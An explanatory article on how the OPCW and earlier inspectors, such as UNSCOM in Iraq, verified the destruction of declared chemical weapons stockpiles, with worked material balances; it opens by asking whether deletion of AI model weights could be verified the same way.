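# Verified destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and why copied AI model weights differ

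## What the stockpiles were and what the treaty requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have while international inspectors watch. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 metric tonnes of chemicals, and Russia and the United States held about 94 per cent of that. On 7 July 2023, the OPCW (2023) announced that the last munition from the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

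### The chemicals and their containers

An agent is the toxic chemical itself, not the munition that carries it. Sulfur mustard, the "mustard gas" of the First World War, is an oily liquid that blisters the skin, eyes and airways, usually hours after contact. Sarin, a nerve agent, blocks an enzyme that muscles need to relax, and a person who inhales enough of the vapour stops breathing within minutes. VX blocks the same enzyme but evaporates very slowly, so it can stay on the ground for days, and a drop on the skin can kill.

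The eight states declared 19,587 tonnes of VX and a closely related Russian agent, 17,440 tonnes of sulfur mustard and 15,047 tonnes of sarin, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Together these made up 72 per cent of the total. Most of the remainder was soman, another nerve agent, and lewisite, a blister agent that contains arsenic.

Such figures are usually given in agent tonnes. An agent tonne is a metric tonne of the chemical, excluding the weight of its shell or container. The name is slightly loose because the OPCW's total also includes precursors, the chemicals used to make agents. Some precursors are ordinary industrial goods. The same list includes 114 tonnes of isopropanol, the alcohol in many hand gels, and 305 tonnes of sodium fluoride. It also lists almost four tonnes as "Unknown".

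Armies kept these agents in artillery shells, rockets, aircraft bombs and bulk containers. Six states had declared stocks by the end of 2008, and the OPCW (2009) put their holdings at 8,679,150 munitions and containers. The mix varied widely between countries. India had 1,044 tonnes of sulfur mustard, with less than 2 per cent of it in shells and the rest in bulk containers, according to *India and its Obligations*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. The last items Russia destroyed were artillery shells filled with VX, according to Isachenkov's Associated Press report *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons* (2017). The last American weapon destroyed was an M55 rocket filled with sarin, according to NACWC, the Indian government's office for the Convention. Tonnage alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a stockpile is to destroy. Workers can drain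 a bulk container, but a rocket like the M55 holds its agent close to an explosive charge and propellant.

### What members must do

The Convention defines chemical weapons broadly. Article II covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions specifically designed to release them, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions, "together or separately", so even an empty shell counts if it was designed for sarin. A toxic chemical is exempt if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same chemical may therefore be a factory's raw material in one country and a weapon in another, and an inspector cannot always tell which from a sample alone.

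Members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. A member that already has some must submit a declaration to the OPCW, which formally states what weapons, chemicals and production plants it has, in what quantities, and where. It must then destroy the weapons, and either destroy the plants or convert them to peaceful use. Fourteen states declared a total of 97 production plants. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 (OPCW, 2024).

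For destruction the Convention sorts weapons into categories, which the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, sets out briefly:

- Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's list of substances with little or no peaceful use. Sulfur mustard, sarin and VX are all on it. The eight states declared 70,494 tonnes.
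- Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, for example phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which industry still uses to make plastics. The total was 1,811 tonnes.
- Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment designed for use with chemical weapons. The OPCW counts these by the piece, and the total was 417,833.

The treaty required its original members to destroy 1 per cent of their Category 1 weapons within three years of its entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten, by 29 April 2007. It allowed extensions, but none beyond April 2012. No possessor state (a member that declared chemical weapons of its own) met the 2007 deadline, and the two with the largest stockpiles also missed the 2012 one.

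### Who runs the treaty

Article VIII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* establishes the OPCW's three main bodies. The Conference of the States Parties includes all members, meets every year and makes the final decisions. It elects 41 member states to the Executive Council for two-year terms. Between Conference sessions, the Council supervises the work and handles doubts about whether a member is complying with the treaty. The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. Inspectors visit the sites, watch the destruction and report what they find, but governments decide how to respond. According to the OPCW, inspectors had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons by the end of August 2025.

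The Convention has 193 members. Israel has signed it but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. None of these four has to declare anything to the OPCW, so the total of 72,304 tonnes excludes any weapons they hold. North Korea is the most important of the four because it is widely believed to keep a stockpile (Forman and Kelle, 2022, *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*).

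### The eight possessor states

Albania was the first to finish destroying its stockpile, which was less than 17 tonnes, in July 2007 (OPCW, 2008). India finished on 16 March 2009 (OPCW, 2010). Russia finished destroying its total of 39,967 tonnes on 27 September 2017 (OPCW, 2017).

| Possessor state | Agent tonnes declared | Destruction of declared stock completed |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 17 | July 2007 |
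| Unnamed state (reportedly South Korea) | not published | July 2008 |
| India | 1,044 | March 2009 |
| Syria | more than 1,300 | January 2016 |
| Russia | 39,967 | September 2017 |
| Libya | about 1,400 | January 2018 |
| Iraq | remnants, not counted in tonnes | March 2018 |
| United States | 27,770 | July 2023 |

Libya's figure in the table is an estimate. By the end of 2008 it had destroyed 551 tonnes of Category 2 chemicals, which the OPCW gave as 39 per cent of that stock, implying a stock of a little over 1,400 tonnes. Its Category 1 stock was much smaller, about 25 tonnes, and had been destroyed by January 2014. The date in the table is for the last of the precursors. Iraq declared what remained of an older programme, and the OPCW leaves those remnants out of its world total.

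OPCW documents call the unnamed state only "a State Party", because its government asked the organisation to treat the name as highly protected information. Forman and Kelle list South Korea among the possessor states without further comment. NTI, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes, also points to South Korea, citing a reported declaration of several thousand tonnes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the OPCW's total of 72,304 tonnes. Subtracting the other seven stocks leaves roughly 1,000 tonnes, give or take several hundred for rounding and later revisions. The larger figure may include the weight of the munitions. South Korea has never publicly acknowledged a declaration, so outsiders have no official figure to check it against.

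### Old and abandoned weapons

All of these figures are for stockpiles, meaning weapons that a government held in storage and could list. The Convention has separate rules for munitions left over from earlier wars. Old chemical weapons are those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to use. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that one state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the second state's consent.

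People are still digging both kinds up. At the end of 2024, according to the OPCW, 19 states had declared 157,445 old items, some 4,000 more than a year before, and reported that they had destroyed about 78 per cent of them. Most recoveries come from the battlefields of the First World War, according to SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*, an article from the peace research institute in Stockholm. By far the largest abandoned stock is in China, where Japanese forces left it behind in the Second World War. China had declared 115,741 such items by the end of 2023 and 153,677 a year later; 118,620 of them no longer exist. (Japan's own count for 2024 is lower by twelve.)

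Armies keep records of their stockpiles, even if the records are poor, but nobody has a list of the chemical weapons buried under fields in Belgium or riverbanks in Manchuria. So the counts of buried weapons keep rising, and no one knows what the final totals will be. When the OPCW announced in 2023 that destruction was complete, it was referring only to declared stockpiles.

### Correct and complete declarations

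A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something on it is not as described, or incomplete, meaning that something is missing from it. Completeness is harder to establish than correctness. Suppose a tenant moves out and gives the landlord three keys, with a note that reads "three keys to the front door". The landlord can confirm that the note is correct by counting the keys and trying each one in the lock. Examining those keys more closely won't reveal a fourth in a friend's drawer, but asking the locksmith how many he cut could help.

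OPCW inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by visiting the stores it lists and comparing the contents with the entries. To judge whether it is complete, they need evidence from elsewhere, such as factory records, purchases of precursors or testimony from people who worked in the programme. A state that wants to conceal part of its stockpile has a strong incentive to limit that evidence.

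The difference between declared and actual stockpiles mattered most in Syria. On 6 January 2016, the Technical Secretariat verified that everything Syria had declared was destroyed. But in 2025 the OPCW told the United Nations that the Secretariat had never been able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete, and in 2026 hidden munitions were discovered there. When the United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023, President Biden also referred only to declared weapons. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that he spoke of the verified destruction of "an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction".

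### AI model weights

Some people also want certain AI models to disappear. A trained AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and to run the model a computer combines them with the user's text to calculate a reply. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, with or without the developer's agreement. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and every copy works as well as the original. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Publishing the weights lets researchers study the model and small firms adapt it, but it also lets users retrain it to drop its safeguards. People who want a model withdrawn may fear that it could help an amateur make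 a weapon or break into computer systems, or they may object that its developer trained it on private or illegal material.

Suppose a developer agrees to withdraw such a model and declares that it has deleted every copy. Could an inspector verify that, as OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemicals? If not, why can inspectors verify the destruction of chemical weapons but not the deletion of a file of numbers?

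## Disposal and inspection before the treaty, 1969 to 1997

### Dumping, burying and burning

Until about 1970, armies got rid of unwanted chemical weapons by dumping them at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Khripunov and Parshall, 1999) cites an estimate that as much as 100,000 tons of agent went into the oceans after the Second World War. That is more than the eight possessor states later declared in total.

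American records of dumping at sea are imprecise. In 2001 the US Army catalogued 74 occasions when American forces had dumped chemical weapons, 32 off American shores and 42 off foreign ones. The list starts in 1918, at an unknown spot in the Atlantic, and has no further entries until 1941, according to *U.S. Disposal of Chemical Weapons in the Ocean*, a briefing for Congress (Bearden, 2007). Nobody knows whether the dumping stopped in those years or went unrecorded. An entry for 1946 lists four "carloads" of mustard shells, and one for 1955 lists "1 or 2 barges" of unspecified toxic munitions. The Army has no coordinates for many of the sites, so nobody can go back and check them.

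The later entries are much better. From 1967 the Army loaded weapons onto old ships and sank them in Operation CHASE, short for "Cut Holes and Sink 'Em", according to CDC's *Recovered Chemical Weapons*. The Army knew that the last cargo, sunk 250 miles off Florida on 18 August 1970, held exactly 12,508 M55 rockets filled with sarin, three sarin shells and one VX land mine. But sunken weapons can remain dangerous however well they are recorded. In the mid-2000s a clam dredger off New Jersey pulled up an old shell full of solidified mustard, which injured three of the technicians who took it apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vast Chemical Dumping Found at Sea*.

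Burning chemical weapons left contaminated soil. In the 1950s, the Soviet military disposed of leaking munitions at Leonidovka, south-east of Moscow, that held over 2,000 tons of mustard, lewisite, phosgene and other agents. Khripunov and Parshall report that surveyors decades later found unacceptably high concentrations of dioxins and other contaminants around the site. Polluted soil is evidence that somebody burned something there, but very poor evidence of how much.

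The United States stopped dumping chemical weapons because of public alarm about health and the sea. In 1969 the National Academy of Sciences, which the Pentagon had asked for advice, recommended destroying or neutralising the weapons instead of burying them intact on land or at sea. The dumping ended the next year and Congress banned it in 1972. Although better records were not the aim, the change also helped inspection, because an inspector can count what goes into a destruction plant.

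The Convention forbids all three of the old methods. Members need not declare weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977 and have not dug up, or that they dumped at sea before 1985. Records like the American ones would probably have been inadequate for a useful declaration of these weapons.

### The American–Soviet agreements

Diplomats in Geneva had been making slow progress on a chemical weapons treaty since the early 1970s. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the world's chemical weapons, agreed to try out the inspections on each other before the treaty was finished. Their foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum of agreement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September.

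The memorandum had two phases. In the first, each side told the other the total weight of its chemical weapons in agent tonnes, which chemicals it had, the shares of each held in munitions and in bulk containers, and where it stored, produced and planned to destroy them. Each also let the other visit some of its military sites and two industrial chemical plants, though the host chose the sites. In the second phase, each side was to hand over a detailed inventory for every storage site, and the other could then choose which sites to inspect to check the inventories.

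The text also provided for challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of any site, declared or not, where one side suspects a breach.

The first exchange of data took place on 29 December 1989, and the two sides finished the first phase in February 1991. The second phase needed new implementing documents and took until 1994. A US government fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), lists five inspections for each side, two of them routine, one a trial challenge inspection and two full challenge inspections. The inspecting side had to choose all five sites from those the other had declared, which removed most of the purpose of a challenge inspection. The experiment gave both countries practice in checking that a declaration was correct but little help in checking that it was complete, and American officials continued to suspect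 that Russia was keeping secret stocks.

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a more ambitious accord on 1 June 1990. Its full text is in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990). Both countries would stop making chemical weapons at once, begin destroying them by the end of 1992, destroy half by the end of 1999, and hold no more than 5,000 agent tonnes each by the end of 2002. Based on the stocks later declared to the OPCW, the Soviet side would have had to destroy about 87 per cent of its stock and the Americans about 82 per cent. The American plant on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific began work in 1990.

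Under the inspection rules, inspectors and instruments would monitor each destruction plant continuously. When one side emptied a storage site, the other could come promptly to confirm that nothing was left, and return once a year to check that nothing had been brought back. Each side would send the other a detailed plan before every year's destruction and a report afterwards. Each side also had to destroy the emptied shells and containers so that nobody could refill them.

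A ceiling of 5,000 tonnes, however, is harder to police than a total ban, under which a single hidden shell is a breach. With a ceiling, inspectors who find a shell have to work out whether it belongs to the permitted stock, and for that they need a reliable count of everything else. The accord addressed this by having each side list its remaining weapons site by site for the other to inspect.

None of this happened, because the accord never entered into force. It left the detailed inspection procedures to a separate document, due by 31 December 1990, and the White House and the Kremlin could not agree on that document, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Khripunov and Parshall partly blame the Russian military, which was also slow to hand over data under the memorandum. After Russia ratified the Convention in 1997, its government saw little reason to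 continue with the bilateral agreements.

Several of their procedures nevertheless survived in the Convention, which also has yearly plans and reports, and inspectors and instruments at the plant while it destroys weapons. SIPRI says that the experience of 1989 and 1990 "partly informs" how states declare weapons to the OPCW and how it verifies destruction. "Partly" seems right, since the memorandum itself took its definitions and reporting format from the draft treaty in Geneva.

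Under the accord, both countries would have cut their stocks to 500 tonnes by the eighth year of the new treaty. A special conference would then have decided whether enough states had joined to justify destroying this reserve. The Convention did not allow for a reserve and required its members to destroy all their stocks.

### UNSCOM at Muthanna

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under international supervision. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, says this power is unlikely to be a model for later inspections. Negotiators in Geneva settled the text of the Convention in September 1992, early in the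 work in Iraq, so most of its lessons came too late for them to use.

Iraq had made its agents at Muthanna, a complex in the desert near Samarra, and UNSCOM had them destroyed at the same site. Workers burned the mustard in an incinerator and broke down the nerve agents with water and chemicals in a converted nerve agent plant. The operation lasted two years, involved about 100 foreign experts, and ended on 14 June 1994. It destroyed over 480,000 litres of agent, over 28,000 munitions, and nearly 1.8 million litres and more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors, according to the United Nations' *Seventh report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994).

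The hard part was getting the agent out of the munitions. UNMOVIC's *The Chemical Weapons Programme* describes how the team first tried to drill into the mustard-filled artillery shells. The drill bit wore out every three or four shells, and the team opened fewer than one shell a day on average. It then tried lowering a small explosive charge into the tube that had held each shell's bursting charge. The explosion broke the tube, and workers could siphon off the mustard. On its best day, the team opened 1,000 shells this way. The sarin rockets were leaking and too dangerous to open beforehand, so the team laid them over containers of diesel fuel in a deep pit, 20 at a time, and blew them open and burned them simultaneously. This method resembled the open-pit burning that the Convention would soon forbid.

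Even with inspectors living on the site, the count was never perfect. In December 1993, when the team had already finished with the bulk mustard, more than 2,000 further munitions turned up. The following March, Iraqi workers levelling some sand hills came across about 1,800 in various conditions. And nobody ever counted the rockets in Bunker 13, which Allied aircraft had bombed. Iraq said that it had held about 2,500 of them. UNSCOM judged the bunker too dangerous to enter, treated the rockets as destroyed and had Iraq seal them in behind concrete. (Iraq declared the remains to the OPCW in 2009.)

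UNSCOM handed Muthanna back to Iraq under a 183-page protocol. The document gives the name and coordinates of every place UNSCOM had used for destruction, and the hazards that remained there.

### Building a material balance

UNSCOM also had to find out whether Iraq had chemical weapons other than those at Muthanna. It used a material balance, which compares the total a country made or acquired with the total it used, destroyed and still has. The two totals should match if the account is correct.

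Iraq's figures for chemical agent, given in UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, part of its final review of January 1999, are an example of this. Iraq said that it had made 3,859 tonnes of agent and put 3,315 tonnes into weapons, which leaves 544. It said that it had discarded about 130 tonnes of the rest in the 1980s, which leaves 414. It declared 412.5 tonnes in bulk storage in January 1991, a difference of less than two tonnes.

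Iraq supplied all of these numbers and could have made them add up. So UNSCOM asked foreign suppliers what they had shipped, and compared Iraq's imports with contracts and letters of credit, the bank guarantees used to pay for them. This only partly succeeded, because suppliers never provided the information UNSCOM needed on several thousand tonnes of precursors, including several hundred tonnes for making VX.

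Iraq's own figures for precursors, the key chemicals used to make agent, did not add up. Iraq said it had bought or made about 20,150 tonnes and used 14,500, which should have left some 5,650 tonnes, but it declared only 3,915. It attributed the missing 1,735 tonnes to spillage, leaks and bad records of deliveries and consumption. That may well have been true, but Iraq could also have turned some of the missing chemicals into agent and not declared it. UNSCOM could not tell from the figures alone which explanation was right.

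Use in war was even harder to check. Iraq said it had fired or otherwise disposed of about 100,000 filled munitions between 1982 and 1988, mostly in its war with Iran. If the true number was lower, some of those weapons might still exist. In July 1998 inspectors found a document at air force headquarters that listed the special munitions the air force had used in that war. Iraqi officials took it from them during the inspection and did not return it.

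### Iraq's secret destruction

In the summer of 1991, a few months after the Security Council had ordered supervised destruction, Iraq secretly destroyed a large quantity of munitions and precursors with no inspector present. This did the worst damage to the account of its stockpile. Iraq admitted the destruction the following year and said that it had not kept full records. It also claimed to have destroyed the weapons programme's documents.

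UNSCOM tried to account for all 127,941 munitions, filled and empty, that Iraq said it had in January 1991. It sorted them by what Iraq said had become of them:

| Iraq's account | Munitions declared | Accepted by UNSCOM | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after the war | 56,281 | 40,048 destroyed under supervision, 16,263 otherwise accounted for | minor counting differences |
| Destroyed during the war | 41,998 | about 34,000 | about 2,000 empty, 550 filled with mustard |
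| Destroyed secretly by Iraq | 29,662 | about 13,660 | 15,900 empty, about 100 filled |

(The figures in the second row fall some 5,400 short of the declared total, and UNSCOM gives no reason.)

How much evidence UNSCOM could recover depended largely on how Iraq had destroyed the weapons. Iraq said that it had blown up 45 special missile warheads, and inspectors dug up the remains of 43 to 45 of them between 1992 and 1998. Iraq presented ingots as the remains of 15,000 rockets and 600 bombs that had been melted down, but UNSCOM could not verify what the metal had once been. Iraq also said that it had poured 1.5 tonnes of VX onto the ground. Soil samples contained traces of a chemical that VX breaks down into, which showed that VX had been there, but the inspectors could not work out how much.

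The excavated warhead fragments supported Iraq's account of the number of warheads. But in 1998 laboratory tests found breakdown products of VX on some of them, which undermined Iraq's consistent claim that its attempts to produce the agent had failed.

UNSCOM was highly confident about what Iraq had physically presented, less confident about what the war had destroyed, and least confident about what Iraq had destroyed on its own. Iraq said it had filled 157 bombs with biological agents and then destroyed them, and inspectors recovered the remains of up to 60. The remains prove that Iraq destroyed about that many. To show that it had destroyed all such bombs, UNSCOM would have needed an independent count of how many there had been, and Iraq said it had destroyed most of the records.

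Because Iraq had lied earlier, each new admission gave inspectors more reason to think that it was still holding something back. From 1995 they increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had no weapons left. UNMOVIC later said that for any inspected country, this was in many cases "a mission impossible". Iraqi officials complained that whatever they did, the inspectors would want more.

UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, and UNMOVIC's had less than four months in the country before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The invading governments then sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons, which it could do without obstruction from an Iraqi government. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, but no stockpile. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. Soldiers kept finding shells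 and rockets from before 1991 for years afterwards, so the destruction had not been total. But Iraq's main claim had been true, though it had been unable to prove it for twelve years. During that time, American and British officials had cited some of UNSCOM's unaccounted-for items as though they were existing weapons, although UNSCOM had established only that the items were unaccounted for.

The United States had similar trouble establishing what it had destroyed in one of its own demolitions. In 1991 its army engineers blew up an Iraqi depot at Khamisiyah without realising that it contained chemical rockets. The U.S. Department of Defense later had to reconstruct what had been destroyed from intelligence reports, photographs and UNSCOM's finds. UNSCOM dug up chemical rockets at one bunker, which confirmed that some had been there. The department remained less certain about a nearby pit,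 where Iraq said it had moved leaking rockets, even though the engineers had no reason to hide anything.

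## How the Convention verifies that a weapon is destroyed

The Convention's articles set out what members must do with their chemical weapons. Most of the procedures for checking compliance are in the Verification Annex, which is as legally binding as the articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The annex leaves many details to a separate agreement for each site. The OPCW's members adopted a model agreement for storage depots in 1999 and another for destruction plants in 2000.

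### What counts as destruction

Part IV(A) of the annex, which covers declared stockpiles and is online as the OPCW's *Declarations*, defines destruction. A state must convert the chemical "in an essentially irreversible way" into something that can't be used to make chemical weapons, and must make the munitions permanently unusable.

Some simple chemical treatments don't meet the first half of this definition on their own. Hot water breaks sulfur mustard down mostly into thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, but which a chemist can also use to make mustard again. A plant that uses this method therefore has to treat the resulting liquid further.

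Each state chooses its own method of destruction, but dumping, burial and open-pit burning are banned. It must destroy the weapons at a designated plant, built and run so that inspectors can verify the process. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 would not have met these requirements, however thorough it was.

### The timetable and the bill

The Convention's original members had to destroy 1 per cent of their Category 1 weapons by April 2000, 20 per cent by April 2002, 45 per cent by April 2004 and all of them by April 2007. Each state also had to finish testing its first destruction plant by April 1999. The first step was small because the negotiators wanted states to gain experience before destroying large quantities. Each percentage applies to a state's own stock, so two rivals that keep to the timetable shrink their stocks in proportion, and neither has to disarm ahead of the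 other. States had five years to destroy their Category 2 and 3 weapons, in equal yearly instalments.

A state that got an extension of the final deadline had to report on its progress every 90 days. The Executive Council sets the schedule for a state that joins after the first ten years.

Paragraph 16 of the OPCW's *Article IV* requires the possessor state to pay for the destruction and, unless the Council decides otherwise, for inspections of its storage and destruction sites. For abandoned weapons, the state that left them behind pays.

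### Declaring and counting the shells

Suppose a country joins the Convention with 10,000 artillery shells in a single depot, each designed to hold 5 kg of sulfur mustard. This example follows the Convention's actual procedure.

The country must submit its declaration within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it. It gives the depot's name and geographical coordinates, with a site diagram showing every storage area. It also gives the type, calibre and number of shells, the nominal weight of agent in each, and the total weight of each chemical. Here the entry would be 10,000 shells at 5 kg each, or 50 tonnes. The nominal weight is the amount of agent each shell was designed to hold, and the country does not have to open its shells to check it.

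From then on, the country may move the shells only to a destruction plant. Its soldiers may continue routine maintenance, which the Technical Secretariat monitors, but they may not replace the agent or the shell bodies.

Inspectors arrive soon after the declaration. The country gets at least 72 hours' notice of this first inspection, and depot staff then have up to three hours to brief the inspectors. The staff must also hand over a list of how many shells of each type are in each building. The inspectors can count every shell on the site, every shell in buildings they choose, or every shell of a particular type.

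The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Storage Facilities* (1999) allows inspectors to confirm the depot's coordinates with their own equipment. They can also pick storage containers for the depot's staff to open, unless the munitions inside are leaking or likely to leak. During the count, the inspectors put seals on the stores. Without seals, somebody could hide a shortfall by moving shells overnight from a building the inspectors had counted to one they had not.

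Inspectors sample some of the shells because a count does not show what is in them. They fix a unique, tamper-evident tag to each shell they choose. Opening a mustard shell in a storage bunker is dangerous, so inspectors can wait to take the sample until the shell reaches the destruction plant. The only firm deadline for sampling is the end of destruction operations.

Inspectors return to the depot until it is empty. The Secretariat times these visits so that the country cannot predict them, and gives 48 hours' notice of each. Instruments can monitor the depot between visits.

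### Agreeing the plan and moving the shells

Before a destruction plant starts work, the country has to send the Secretariat the plant's design drawings, including the piping, and its flow rates, temperatures, pressures and the share of agent the process is meant to destroy. The Secretariat drafts an inspection plan at least 270 days before the plant starts and makes its first visit at least 240 days before. The Executive Council should finish reviewing the plan at least 180 days before.

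Inspectors then get access at least 60 days before destruction starts, to test their equipment and do a final engineering review. They use the review partly to confirm that the plant matches its drawings, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry agent away before it was destroyed. The country also submits a yearly plan of what it will destroy, where and when.

The country must send written notice to the leader of the inspection team at the plant at least four hours before a shipment leaves the depot. The notice includes the types and quantities on board, the expected departure and arrival times, the means of transport, and whether any of the shells are tagged. If each shipment carries 250 shells, the fortieth shipment should empty the depot. The Secretariat then confirms that nothing is left there and removes its instruments.

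When shells arrive at the plant, inspectors check the number and type against the notice. They can seal the transit containers until workers open them and the inspectors can count what is inside. The shells then go to a temporary holding area, where the inspectors can tag more of them for sampling.

### Inside the plant

Inspectors have access to the plant whenever it is destroying weapons. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) gives them the right to verify the number and type of munitions going into the destruction area. Machines then open each of the invented shells and drain the mustard.

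The annex requires that inspectors be able to verify the type and quantity of weapons destroyed, but leaves the procedure, including how to weigh the drained mustard, to each plant's own agreement. For example, a plant could weigh every shell before and after draining, or weigh the tank that collects the mustard.

Once workers have opened the tagged shells, the inspectors can check that the chemical inside is the one declared. Plant staff normally take a sample while the inspectors watch, and the country may keep a portion of it. If possible, the inspectors analyse the sample on site. If it has to go elsewhere, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must test it.

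While the plant burns the mustard or breaks it down, the inspectors monitor conditions such as temperature, pressure and the concentration of the chemicals used to treat it. They never operate the plant. If they want the staff to do something, they ask the country's representative.

Inspectors then check what is left. For each plant, the country and the OPCW agree on a list of the expected end products, the tests for identifying them and the percentage of toxic chemical remaining in them. The annex does not set one worldwide figure for that percentage. An army could refill the shell bodies, so after workers have decontaminated the metal, the inspectors verify that it has been cut up or crushed beyond use.

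Inspectors also watch for chemical agent being taken out of the plant instead of destroyed. They can place seals at agreed points around the plant and, if the agreement covering the plant allows it, search certain vehicles as they leave.

### The final record

An inspector signs each measurement that the team takes or requests. If the team and the country cannot agree on a figure, each can record its own method and result.

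At the end of an inspection, the team gives the country its preliminary findings in writing. The team leader signs them, and the country's representative countersigns only to show that the country has taken note of them. The inspectors write their final report within ten days, and the country can attach comments. If the report leaves doubts that the country cannot clear up, or suggests a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council.

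Each year, the country reports what it destroyed at each plant, and the Secretariat confirms the figure. Within 30 days of finishing, the country certifies that it has destroyed everything. The inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders usually see a total the OPCW confirmed, without the measurements behind it.

### What inspectors see and what instruments record

Inspectors cannot watch mustard agent break down inside a furnace or a sealed reactor, so they rely on instruments for much of what happens in the plant. Many of these instruments belong to the country under inspection. The annex directs inspectors to use the plant's routine data where it is good enough for their purposes, "with appropriate data authentication". They may inspect the plant's instruments and have them tested in their presence. They may also install their own instruments at agreed places and protect them with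 seals that reveal tampering. The country may inspect the inspectors' instruments too.

At a plant like the one in the example, the evidence would come roughly from these sources:

| Step | What inspectors can see | What comes from instruments or records |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | intact seals, the number of shells | the shipping notice, depot records |
| Draining | shells entering the area, tagged shells after opening | the weight of the drained mustard |
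| Destruction | the plant at work, the control room | temperature, pressure, concentrations |
| Residue | staff taking samples | laboratory results |
| Scrap | crushed or cut shell bodies | the weight of the metal |

A country that wanted to steal mustard agent could try to falsify the plant's scales. But the scales would still have to pass a test, and the false weights would have to agree with the number of shells the inspectors had counted.

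### A worked balance

At the end, inspectors can compare the amount the country declared with the amount the plant destroyed, a small material balance. The figures here are invented.

The country declared 10,000 shells with 5 kg of mustard agent in each, or 50,000 kg. The plant drained and weighed 48,900 kg. Old mustard partly solidifies, so some stuck to the inside of the shells and was later burned off in a furnace, unweighed. To estimate this residue, workers scraped out 100 shells and found an average of 0.1 kg in each, or 1,000 kg for all 10,000. That accounts for 49,900 kg and leaves 100 kg unexplained.

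Whether 100 kg is suspicious depends on how accurate the measurements are. Suppose that the scales could be wrong by 150 kg over the whole operation and the estimate of the residue by 200 kg. The two errors have nothing to do with each other, and may partly cancel out, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(150² + 200²) = 250 kg

The missing 100 kg is well within this margin. It amounts to 10 grams per shell, and the factory may have slightly underfilled them.

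A margin of 250 kg equals the contents of 50 shells, so inspectors could not detect the theft of 50 shells by weight alone. They would detect it by counting, because only 9,950 of the 10,000 shells would arrive. Weighing is more useful if the country secretly emptied 200 shells before shipping them. The count would then be right, but the balance would be short by another 1,000 kg, four times the margin of error.

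The country could fill those 200 shells with water to make up the weight, but the inspectors also take samples. If they had tagged 100 of the 10,000 shells at random, the chance that at least one contained water would be about 87 per cent. Together, the three checks make it hard for the country to cheat on a large scale with weapons it has declared.

### Five hundred shells in a shed

Now suppose that the country had 10,500 shells all along and kept 500 of them in a shed that it did not declare.

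| | No hidden shells | 500 hidden shells |
|---|---|---|
| Shells declared | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Shells counted at the plant | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mustard declared | 50,000 kg | 50,000 kg |
| Mustard drained | 48,900 kg | 48,900 kg |
| Residue in shells | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Unexplained | 100 kg | 100 kg |
| Shell bodies scrapped | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Mustard still in the country** | **none known** | **2,500 kg** |

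The hidden shells don't change any figure in the balance. The mustard in them weighs ten times the margin of error, but better scales would not help because nobody weighs those shells. The balance tests whether the declared amounts are correct, so the inspectors could do everything right and truthfully report that the country had destroyed its declared stockpile, without learning that the declaration was incomplete.

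The Convention requires some information that could expose the shed. A country must declare every chemical weapons production plant it has had since 1946, including how many tonnes of each agent the plant made and which munitions it filled. It must also declare transfers of chemical weapons to or from other countries since 1946 if they exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. If the filling plant's records showed 52.5 tonnes of mustard going into shells, the inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 2.5 tonnes.

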